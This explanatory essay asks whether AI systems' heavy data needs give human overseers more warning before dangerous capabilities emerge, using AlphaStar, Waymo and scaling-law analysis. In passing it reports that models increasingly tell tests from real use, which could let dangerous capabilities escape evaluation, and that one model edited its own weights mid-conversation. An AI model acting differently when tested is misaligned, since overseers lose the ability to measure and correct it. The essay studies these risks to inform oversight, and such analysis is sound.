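# Do AI systems that need a lot of data give human overseers more warning time?

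## The argument that slow learning buys time

Today's AI systems need much more practice than people do to learn a skill. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that developers train leading language models on close to a million times as much text as a person takes in by adulthood. This need for practice supports a hopeful argument about safety. If a system can learn a dangerous skill only through long practice, its overseers (staff at the company that builds it, outside evaluators, regulators and the public) may see the skill coming and have time to respond. The warning time is the time between the first detectable sign of a dangerous capability and its arrival. Whether a need for data lengthens it depends a good deal on how these systems learn.

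### How a model learns

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build such a model. In pretraining, the model works through trillions of tokens (units of text, each about three quarters of an English word) and predicts what comes next, while a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much else, because all of these help it predict text.

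The next stage of training is reinforcement learning (RL). The model tries tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. Patel notes that a model may produce hundreds or thousands of rollouts for a single task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Since early 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from RL and from giving models more computation when they are used, and less from making models larger.

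After deployment, a model's parameters, or weights, stay fixed unless developers train it further. The model can still learn from its current input, such as a manual or a few worked examples (in-context learning), but each new conversation starts from the same parameters. This helps overseers because the model in use remains the one evaluators tested, though that may change. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that diagnosed its own failures and edited its own weights within one conversation, without a training run. It then did significantly better on problems it had never seen.

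Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) represent it with a curve *f*(*d*), the performance a system reaches with an amount of data *d*. They assume that the curve always rises but flattens past some point, because the millionth example teaches less than the first. The flattening can be severe. For instance, if the error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, halving it takes four times the data, and halving it again takes sixteen times the original amount.

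A more efficient learner gets from *d* examples what the old one got from some larger number *g*(*d*), so its curve is *f*(*g*(*d*)). In a simple case *g*(*d*) = 10*d*, and the new learner gets as much from a thousand examples as the old one got from ten thousand. Tucker and colleagues describe two effects of this change. The curve moves left, so that a given level of performance takes less data, and it moves up, so that a given dataset yields more performance. They were mainly interested in competition between firms, but both shifts also affect warning time. The leftward shift reduces the data needed to reach a skill that no system has yet. The upward shift is harder for overseers to deal with, because a company with a large dataset can get a more capable system by retraining on the data it already has. Some abilities also matter only past a threshold (a driverless car has no mass market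 until it performs well enough), so one retraining can take a system past a dangerous threshold even if the curve is smooth.

### Why speed has long seemed to matter

People argued about the speed of AI progress, or "takeoff", well before the present dispute over data. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Tom Davidson gave warning as one of the main reasons takeoff speed matters. With a slower takeoff, clear evidence of danger has longer to appear before the point of no return, and more people are paying attention when it does. Researchers also have longer to work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, which is probably the most useful kind of alignment work.

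Davidson distinguished how fast capabilities improve from how fast they change the world. Regulation or caution could delay the use of a capable system for years, and economic statistics would show very little in the meantime. He warned that economic signs might appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist.

Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, meaning the amount of calculation used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, the transition takes eight years. Accounting for partly capable AI speeding up research reduced this to about five years, and sampling over the uncertain inputs gave a median near three. A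 tenth of the runs gave less than ten months and another tenth gave more than twelve years. Davidson described his probabilities as still very much in flux.

The model behind this calculation counts software and compute as inputs to AI development but leaves out data and training environments, which the summary published by Open Philanthropy lists as a limitation. In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a reviewer suggested that the quality of datasets might slow progress and asked whether artificial data could stay faithful to the real world. The argument that slow learning buys time assumes, in effect, that data is the input that will hold development back. Davidson returned to the question in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He concluded that a shortage of data would slow a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised runaway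 in which AI systems improve AI software without needing more hardware, but would probably not make it take more than twice as long.

### Four premises

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, makes the fullest case on the hopeful side in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He argues that a system cannot get good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data for that practice. For most tasks the data does not exist, so even a more efficient learner would have nothing to learn from. Simulation cannot supply it, in his view, because much of what a system would need to learn depends on how customers, voters and rivals will actually behave, which nobody knows in advance. He concludes that progress outside programming must come through slow and expensive use in the real economy, which he calls "great news".

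His target is the idea that a general superintelligence could emerge quickly from a sealed data centre. To turn the reasoning into a claim about warning, one has to add something about what people can see and what they can do. The whole then comes to four premises:

1. A dangerous skill takes a large amount of experience to learn.
2. Getting that much experience takes a long time.
3. Meanwhile the process leaves detectable signs, or produces weaker systems that show part of the skill.
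4. Overseers look at these signs and systems, understand them, and can act before the skill arrives.

The conclusion depends on all four.

Present systems give decent support to the premise that AI needs a lot of experience to learn a skill. Reed points to how patchy their abilities are, and to an account by Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, in which one engineer spends a week on an environment that patches a single observed failure. A system that learned from as little data as humans do would undercut this premise, and so would a model that could pick up the skill from its current input. Slow learning can also fail to provide warning time if the skill takes an enormous amount of experience but the company already has it. Reed exempts programming from his argument because the internet holds records of the work itself, whereas for most jobs it holds only descriptions and advice.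 Davidson expects companies to train on cybersecurity tasks because practice there carries over to AI research. A dangerous skill close to programming might therefore emerge from training that companies wanted to do anyway.

A system can get even a huge amount of experience quickly if many copies of it can gather that experience at once, or if a machine can generate it. Evidence against the second premise would show that skills hold up in the real world after a system has learned them from synthetic data (data that a model or program produces), from self-play (practice against opponents or on problems of the system's own making) or in a simulator.

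*Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the most radical case against the claim that slow learning gives overseers warning signs and weaker systems to study. It argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet worked out. It guesses that once researchers find something similar, getting from a system that looks irrelevant to a superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work and very little training compute, with no earlier version in use to observe. The brain shows that a far more efficient learner is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that the useful but harmless stage would be so short. The essay also concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. Still, if a new method did go from toy problems to expert work with nothing in between, overseers would have no weaker systems to learn from.

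Overseers may also see the signs but fail to act on them. The safety report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who move early risk ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists several ways automated research could make this worse: companies employ fewer human researchers, those who remain lose the hands-on knowledge that lets them spot errors, and faster progress leaves them less time to decide. If evidence showed that oversight weakens in these ways as AI takes over more of the research, the last premise would fail, even if learning stayed slow. Overseers can act only during the oversight window, the part of the warning time that remains after the delay in noticing.

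### Slow learning and visible learning

The second and third premises are easy to confuse because driverless cars, the standard example of slow learning, practised for years on public roads, where people could see them. But a company can spend just as long training a model in private. The safety report finds that outsiders know little about how developers build and test their most advanced models, and even less about systems that companies use only internally. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI-driven research. The companies are best placed to measure how much AI is speeding up their own work, but competition and fear of regulation may make them reluctant to share the figures, and outsiders would get far less reliable answers from indirect signals.

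Access to a model does not guarantee that overseers will get a warning either. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and according to the safety report, this could let a dangerous capability go undetected in evaluation. Overseers might therefore test a slow-learning model regularly and still miss such a capability.

The reverse case is learning that is fast but visible. When a model edits its own weights, the whole change can fit into one conversation, which its operators could log and read in full. They would know exactly what had happened but would have had almost no time to prevent it.

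If Reed's argument is right, slow learning and visible learning do go together after all, because a system that can learn a skill only in the economy must learn it among customers, competitors and officials. The kind of experience a skill requires would then matter at least as much as the amount.

### Three kinds of experience

Recorded human data, meaning text, video and demonstrations by experts, adds no further delay where it already exists. New recordings take time, but many people can make them at once. Davidson calculates that a thousand people in one occupation, wearing cameras and recording their screens, would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. He is less sure that their employers would hand it over. Reed replied, as reported in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that the first round of such recordings would not work, that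 learning to use this new kind of data would also take time, and that small delays like these could add up to years. Collecting the data may leave public traces. Patel points his readers to the job listings of data companies, which advertise for lawyers to write realistic securities filings and for consultants to write market research. An overseer could use the same listings as a rough guide to what developers want their next models to do.

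The argument that slow learning buys time is strongest when a system has to learn from real-world trials. A road test or a drug trial takes as long as the events it tests, and other people are usually present. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours of training by playing against itself. The developers of self-driving cars also relied on repeated practice, but safety and practical limits slowed each round, and the work has taken decades. Even people who expect very fast progress mostly accept that there will be such delays. For example, a superb AI scientist might still have to wait sixty years to find out which medicines slow ageing.

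The argument is weakest for machine-made data, because compute sets the pace of learning and nobody outside the data centre need see it happening. The method works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, because a developer can then generate problems in bulk and keep only the solutions that pass. Reed doubts that it works far beyond such fields, and even in coding the checks are unreliable. Almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, would not satisfy the people who maintain the software. Machine-made data also depends on human data. Patel regards RL as a way of manufacturing data, in which a developer spends compute on many attempts and trains the model on those that a checker approves, but the model must first have some chance of reaching a right answer, which it gets from demonstrations by human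 experts. That dependence on people may greatly slow the learning of a skill like negotiation. It is less reassuring about breaking into computer systems, because the work consists largely of text and code, which the internet already holds in enormous quantities, and a program can often tell whether an attack succeeded.

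## When a need for experience becomes a delay in calendar time

A system that needs a thousand years of practice may not have to wait a thousand years for it, because a thousand copies can practise for one year each and pool what they learn. Let *D* be the amount of experience a skill requires, *k* the number of copies gathering it at the same time, and *s* the speed at which each copy gathers it, relative to real time. The delay on the calendar is then

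*T* = *D* / (*k* × *s*)

Suppose a skill takes 100 years of practice. One robot in the real world (*k* = 1, *s* = 1) would need all 100 years, while a thousand robots would need about five weeks. A thousand simulated robots running at ten times real-time speed would finish in under four days. Low sample efficiency makes *D* large, but a company with enough compute can often make *k* × *s* large too.

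The real delay can be longer for two reasons. First, some experience cannot be divided into shorter pieces. A drug trial with five years of follow-up takes five years whether it has a hundred patients or ten thousand. If the shortest useful piece of experience lasts a time *L*, then *T* cannot fall below *L* / *s*, however many copies there are. Second, experience can be partly serial, meaning that the learner must see how one attempt turns out before it can usefully make the next. Copies can gather only the parallel part side by side.

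The other complication is that one pass is seldom enough. Developers collect data, train a system, put it to work, and discover failures that the data did not cover, so they go back and collect more. If this takes *n* rounds, and each round needs an amount of experience *d* plus a time *c* for training, testing and getting permission, then

*T* = *n* × (*d* / (*k* × *s*) + *c*)

Adding copies shrinks only the first term in the bracket. Once there are many copies, most of the delay comes from the number of rounds and the fixed time each round takes.

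### Thirteen thousand years in 44 days

AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned to play the video game StarCraft II partly by copying human players. Each player in the game runs an economy and commands hundreds of units in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They first trained the program to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. They then ran 44 days of reinforcement learning, in which twelve versions of the program (agents) played one another and earlier copies of themselves. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of the game's rated human players.

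The paper doesn't give the total amount of play, but it includes enough detail to calculate it. The usual estimate, about 13,300 years, comes from a LessWrong essay answering Steven Byrnes, the researcher who wrote *Foom & Doom 1*. Each agent's learning program processed about 50,000 game steps a second and used every step twice, so about 25,000 were new. A step covered an average of 0.369 seconds of game time. Twelve agents therefore gained 12 × 25,000 × 0.369, or roughly 110,000 seconds of play, for every second of real time. This rate is *k* × *s*, and over 44 days it gives about 13,300 years of play.

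The whole gain came from running many copies in parallel. Each agent had 16,000 matches going at the same time, for 192,000 in all. Dividing 110,000 by 192,000 gives an *s* of about 0.6, so the average match ran somewhat slower than a game between people. Each agent's matches also picked up its updated parameters every ten seconds, so its copies shared what they learned almost immediately, and human apprentices have no comparable way to do this.

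The 13,300 years cover all twelve agents, so each one played for about 1,100 years, at about 9,200 times real time. This fits reasonably well with a DeepMind figure for an earlier version, which bit-tech quoted. Each of those agents played for up to 200 years in 14 days, or about 5,200 times real time.

Waiting between rounds took up hardly any of the 44 days. Vinyals and colleagues trained some agents, which they called exploiters, only to find weaknesses in the main agents, and the main agents then practised against whatever the exploiters had found. The run produced almost 900 distinct players this way. In the formula, *n* was large and *c* was close to zero, because no person had to notice a failure and decide what to do about it.

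The run also shows how little warning time such training can leave. After imitation alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players. It was in the top 0.5% after 27 more days and in the top 0.15% at the end. An overseer who took the imitation stage as a warning would have had six weeks to respond before the run ended, and one who waited for the test at 27 days would have had 17 days. The run used 384 of Google's specialised chips, plus ordinary processors to run the games.

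StarCraft is a favourable case because the game is itself a program, so a developer can start another match whenever a processor is free, and every match has a clear result. Vinyals and colleagues also found that recordings of human games were critical to AlphaStar's good performance. Those recordings already existed and amounted to about 18 years of play.

### Practice at road speed

On a public road *s* is 1, and *k* is the number of cars. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, that is about 1,500 years of driving. AlphaStar's agents accumulated as much play in five days. Even if all of Waymo's 4,488 cars drove day and night, they would gather experience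 at about a twenty-fifth of AlphaStar's rate.

The wait is even longer when a system must learn from rare events. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study covering about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. A developer who wants a hundred crashes to learn from needs about 25 million miles of driving at the human rate and 78 million at Waymo's. Developers can also learn from near misses and recreate dangerous moments in a simulator, but for any skill learned in the world, the time between informative failures still grows as the system improves.

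Companies also cannot put as many cars on the road as they like. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo enters a new area by running trials on a closed course and then testing on public roads in phases. It operates in 15 US cities. Narayanan and Kapoor base their comparison with AlphaZero on delays of this kind, and Transformer cites that comparison as evidence that feedback from the real world sets the pace of learning.

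The case is good evidence about *k* and *s* on public roads, but weaker evidence about how long a future system would need, because *D* may be large for reasons unrelated to roads. The LessWrong essay suggests one reason, which is that the network that steers a car has to fit on the car's own computer. In Tesla's current cars, that computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, compared with more than 1,100 for the machines that typically serve a leading language model. Small networks generally need more data than large ones to reach the same performance, so some of those millions of miles may be making up for a small computer.

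Byrnes focuses on the learning method instead. He argues that no existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, since that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. The essay's author disputes how much easier it would be, and gives about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. A thousand cars would collect that much driving in less than a day, so the delay would nearly vanish even though each car would gather experience no faster than it does now.

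### Seven months of closed lanes

Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows what regulators can do while a system learns slowly on public roads. In April and May 2026, its cars drove past ramp closures and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company paused freeway trips in several cities to work on the problem and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The fault came back, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9.

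On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the department acted because three cars had entered an active construction zone despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were forming a blockade. Before its cars can return, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company also suspended freeway trips in its other markets and recalled its whole fleet twice, once over closed lanes and once because cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. At the end of November it still had no remedy for one of the two faults.

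This one narrow failure led to a pause and a recall, then recurred, all within about seven months. The state stepped in before anyone was hurt, and Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the incidents. Slow learning helped, because regulators could see that the first repair had failed and had time to respond before the company found a better one. But it also helped that the failures happened in front of construction crews, police and other drivers, one of whom filmed the car at the blockade. The department also had the legal power to act, and it could bar the cars from freeways while still allowing them on city streets.

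Driverless cars also differ from the hazards that the argument about warning time is meant to cover. They are dangerous because of what they have not yet learned, so practice makes them safer, whereas a system learning to break into computer networks becomes more dangerous with practice. That system's early failures would harm nobody and would look like an ordinary program failing at an ordinary task, so overseers would have much less reason to intervene early. The cars are good evidence that regulators can act on slow and visible learning when they have the authority, but they don't show whether anyone would recognise growing competence as a warning.

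### A thousand people with cameras

Self-driving cars collect experience by driving, but a system that learns office work or a trade could instead study recordings of people who already do it. Davidson, writing for Forethought, estimates that recording a thousand workers for four months would yield 300 years of experience, or more than seven working lives. This estimate applies the formula with *s* = 1 and *k* = 1,000. Each occupation could have its own thousand workers recording at the same time, so collecting experience for the whole economy would take no longer than for one job.

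The estimate assumes that *D* is small, because Davidson is describing the period after a software intelligence explosion, when he expects AI to learn from about as little experience as people do. Such a system would need no more than 300 years of experience. He accepts that today's algorithms would need far more. If a job takes a person ten years to master and a system needs a thousand times as much experience, *D* is 10,000 years, and a thousand recorders would take a decade to supply it. A hundred thousand recorders would take about five weeks, though few occupations have that many experts willing to be filmed.

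Davidson also allows for a smaller *k* in some jobs. When a skill is specific to one role, the AI would have to shadow the one person who has it, as an apprentice does. Companies may also refuse to share recordings that reveal their competitive advantages. He thinks they could agree to exclusive deals, in which a system trained on a firm's data works only for that firm. Each system would then learn more slowly, because it would have one firm's recordings instead of the whole industry's. Overall, he guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

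Tom Reed's objection is mainly about the number of rounds. Writing in Transformer about the general idea rather than Davidson's figures, he considers an even more generous version, in which every employee of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC wears a camera, narrates the job and answers the AI's questions. He suspects that developers would need months of such data just to begin, and that a failed first round and other small delays would then add several years to the process.

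Suppose each round takes four months of recording and two months of training and diagnosis. One round then takes half a year, and six take three years. Later rounds could be shorter if developers record only the situations that caused trouble, but the two months of training and diagnosis would remain. Davidson and Reed could therefore agree on every number in the original estimate and still disagree about whether the result arrives in months or years. Nobody has run the experiment, so neither has direct evidence for *n*. Waymo's experience with roadworks slightly favours Reed's view, because a well-funded company needed more than one round to fix a single, clearly described fault. However, a learner as efficient as Davidson expects might have needed fewer rounds.

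Reed's other worry is tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people cannot easily put into words. A camera records that an engineer adjusted a machine, but it may not show which faint sign prompted the adjustment. Narration helps only with what the engineer can explain. A more efficient learner would presumably infer more from the same footage, as apprentices do, so this worry applies most to present systems. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, also told Transformer that experts are scarce and that rushing the work would "just produce slop". His company sells that work, so he has an interest in stressing its difficulty, but he also deals with this limit every day.

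The length of the recordings is also a problem. Three hundred years of recordings in four-month pieces would not show anything that takes five years from start to finish. Recordings of a thousand managers would show many hiring decisions but almost none of their long-run results. Recording people at different stages of similar projects would fill part of the gap, but the AI would still not see how one person's early choice worked out years later. This hardly matters for learning the work of an electrician or a bookkeeper, but those results are much of what there is to learn about building a company or running a ministry.

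### What can be copied, sped up or only waited for

Whether a need for experience turns into a long delay thus depends a great deal on the domain.

| Domain | Can many copies practise at once? | Can practice run faster than real time? | What causes most of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Yes | Often | Compute |
| Code | Yes | Usually, except where programs take long to run | Compute and the building of reliable tests |
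| Driving | Yes, with one car per copy | Only in a simulator | Fleet size, rare events and safety rules |
| Laboratory work | Partly, with more benches and robots | Rarely | The pace of reactions and growing cells |
| Clinical trials | Yes, with more patients | No | Follow-up time and approval |
| Running an organisation | Hardly | No | The years it takes for decisions to play out |

Most real skills belong to more than one row. AI research, for example, is mostly code, but testing a new training method can mean waiting for a long training run to finish, and running more copies of the AI researcher does not shorten that wait.

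Among dangerous skills, only those of large-scale power involve experience that a system would have to wait for: leading an armed force, winning a political struggle, and keeping a big organisation together against opponents who adapt. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine's war effort most, and his argument against simulation applies to enemies as much as to customers. Overseers could reasonably expect years of warning before a system acquires these skills, if it has to learn them by practice.

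Laboratory work on biological weapons is also slow, because cultures take time to grow and failed experiments have to be repeated. This slowness protects better against an AI that acts alone than against one that helps a person who already has laboratory skills. A model does not need to master laboratory work to be dangerous, because it could give such a person written guidance, and it can learn much of what that guidance requires from text.

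Persuasion is a mixed case. A conversation runs at human speed, so *s* is 1, but a popular chatbot holds a huge number of conversations at once and can often tell within minutes whether the other person has changed their mind. A company that trained on those outcomes could gather centuries of practice in a day. Finding out whether a changed belief lasts, or whether a relationship built over months can move someone to act against their own interests, is still slow.

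Attacks on software are the quickest to learn. A developer can run thousands of copies of a target program, let a model attack all of them, and reset them within seconds. There is still some delay at the start, because skilled people have to design the training tasks. Trajectory Labs builds environments for training models against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers" (specialists in simulated attacks) to design the tasks. Live networks with alert defenders are also harder to copy than programs. But once an environment exists, compute is the main limit on practice, much as it was for AlphaStar. An AI that could do serious damage through computer networks alone would not need the slower skills first, so overseers cannot count on the years those skills would take to learn.

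## How far AI systems lag behind human learners, and whether the gap is closing

How soon AI systems acquire a skill depends as much on *D*, the amount of experience the skill requires, as on how many copies can practise at once. Nobody can measure *D* for a skill that no system has yet, so people usually argue from a comparison with human learners, who need very little experience. The best case for warning time would be that AI systems need far more experience than humans and continue to.

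### Two hundred million words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words per waking hour, which adds up to about 200 million words, or roughly 270 million tokens, by age 18. Developers train frontier models (the most capable of their time) on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on ten trillion tokens gets about 40,000 times as many as the person, and one trained on two hundred trillion gets about 750,000 times as many, which Patel rounds up to nearly a million.

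Patel also compares humans and AI systems on physical tasks. He says people learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not taught AI systems to do complex, open-ended work with one. He also notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the 16 years of growing up count as training, he estimates that the teenager needs 1,000 to 10,000 times less of it than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

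That last figure looks too high for Waymo. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Waymo's cars have driven without a driver for about 13.5 million hours, which is 145 times as long. Waymo also learned from test drives and simulated driving, so the true ratio is larger, but it depends heavily on what one counts.

The text comparison is loose in a similar way. A frontier model learns dozens of languages, most academic subjects and a great deal of programming from its trillions of tokens, while a person learns only a small fraction of that. Because some of the text goes toward this breadth, the gap for any single skill is presumably smaller than the overall gap.

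### What evolution could have supplied

One common objection is that people do not start from nothing, because billions of years of evolution did for them what pretraining does for a model. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. He puts it at three gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. (Three billion genetic letters at two bits each would actually fit into less than one gigabyte, which strengthens his argument.) The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and recording even one bit for each would take more than 12 terabytes. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for the learning process and good goals for that process to pursue, and that each person still has to learn the equivalent of the parameters during life.

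This is convincing about stored knowledge, but it doesn't settle how much good settings help. A very short learning rule could still reduce the training data needed by trillions of tokens. That is a problem for anyone who relies on AI systems learning slowly, because if what makes people learn efficiently fits into less than a gigabyte, researchers might one day find it and write it down.

Patel's other reply is stronger, because it compares the two learners after both have had their general education. He argues that an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, while a pretrained model still needs hundreds of experts to write examples, grading rules and explanations for each skill its developers want to add. He leaves out what a model can learn from a manual included in its prompt.

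### What a child takes in through the eyes

Word counts leave out what children see, hear and touch. A 2026 estimate for vision starts from the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres per eye, each carrying roughly 10 bits a second. Because the two eyes see nearly the same scene, together they supply only about 1.2 times as much information as one, or 12 million bits a second. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds and has therefore taken in about 2.4 × 10^15 bits. A text corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about four bits of real information per token, holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits. On these figures, the child has taken in 15 times as much information as a model trained on that corpus.

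Patel gets a very different answer. He estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, far fewer than the model receives. The two estimates differ mainly in how they treat repetition. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay on gwern.net, calls the raw bitrate meaningless because most of what the senses deliver is predictable. Someone who stares at a computer screen for an hour receives billions of bits and learns almost nothing from most of them. The essay puts the content of an image at a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. At 300 tokens per waking second, 18 years would supply about 110 billion tokens, which agrees with Patel's upper range.

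People who lack a sense provide a more direct test. Patel says that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that a deaf person who learns through signing and reading takes in far fewer than 200 million words. Byrnes makes the same point about people who are both deaf and blind. *Catapulting* also describes fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, as often normal in deaf and blind people, but says they do much worse on language tasks.

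If that is right, the amount of input matters for some abilities and hardly at all for others. A person can apparently become a good general learner without enormous amounts of visual data, so that data cannot be what makes people efficient. Sighted people may still need much less text because of it, since a child who has seen a zebra needs fewer sentences about zebras. Frontier models also train on images and video, and a fair comparison would have to include those in the models' total.

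Another possible explanation is that children choose what to learn. In theory, a learner that always asks the most informative question needs far less data than one that doesn't choose its data. *Catapulting* doubts that this explains much, because children choose poorly. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game almost at random.

### A game with its clues removed

Unlike a network that starts from random parameters, an adult who takes up a new task already has decades of knowledge about how the world works. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids spikes and an angry pink creature to fetch a key and open a door. Then they made versions with the same layout, rules and shortest route, but disguised some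 of the usual clues. A separate group of 120 people played each version, told only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly.

| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks replaced recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
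| Dangerous things looked pleasant, and useful ones dangerous | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders all looked different from one another | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues about objects disappeared | 20 minutes | 40 |

The most useful clues were general ones. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were, or couldn't assume that similar things behave alike, than when they couldn't recognise a key. Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first when the objects were shown as plain blocks. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and many reported that they could finish only by memorising the game. Dubey and colleagues raised the pay for that version from $1 to $2.25 because so many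 players gave up, so the average time of 20 minutes may understate how hard it was.

The researchers compared people with a machine in a smaller game because the main one was too large for the RL methods of the time. People finished the small game in about 3,000 key presses, or about 6,500 when its textures gave no clues. An RL program designed to seek out novelty needed about four million in both versions. Disguising the clues cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. In the main game, removing all the visual clues slowed people elevenfold. If removing them had the same effect in the small game, people would still be about 120 times as efficient as the program. People also kept some knowledge that the program lacked, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left.

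Prior experience therefore explains much of the human advantage, but the experiment cannot show whether it explains all of it. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists other narrow comparisons in which networks seem about as efficient as people or animals. For instance, researchers have trained models on as much language as a child hears, and have raised chicks in virtual reality to compare their vision with a network's. The essay treats these results as a puzzle, because networks that do so well on small tasks should not need trillions of tokens for general competence.

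If people learn quickly mainly because of what they already know, then a pretrained model has already had most of the data it needs. It could learn each further skill, including a dangerous one, from little additional data, which could give overseers less warning. Patel's figure of hundreds of experts per skill is the best evidence that this has not happened yet, at least for skills that developers teach through further training.

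### What an infinitely large model would save

Size might also explain the gap. Patel estimates that frontier models have about five trillion parameters, while the brain has 100 trillion synapses. Larger models need less data to reach a given pretraining loss. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, a model twenty times larger might learn as efficiently as a person.

Patel answers with a formula that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted an equation to the results:

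*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. People call this the Chinchilla law, after a model that the same researchers trained.

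Training takes an amount of compute roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so on a fixed budget a developer who doubles the size of a model must halve the data. The best split is the one at which a small shift in either direction no longer lowers the loss. This happens when

α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β

which means that the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty. Now let the number of parameters grow to infinity. The size penalty vanishes, so the data penalty can rise to fill the space it leaves without making the loss any worse. If *D*′ is the smaller amount of data that the infinite model needs, then

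*B*/*D*′^β = (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β

and therefore

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The DeepMind researchers estimated α at 0.3392 and β at 0.2849, which gives a saving of about 8.5 times, close to Patel's figure of about ten. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found errors in those estimates. The curve-fitting software had stopped too early, and the published numbers were rounded too heavily. Their own fit gives 0.3478 and 0.3658, which lowers the saving to 7.1 times. The correction also removed an inconsistency between the roughly 70 tokens per parameter that the old constants implied and the 20 that the DeepMind team had used to train Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original advice on how to split a compute budget holds up well.

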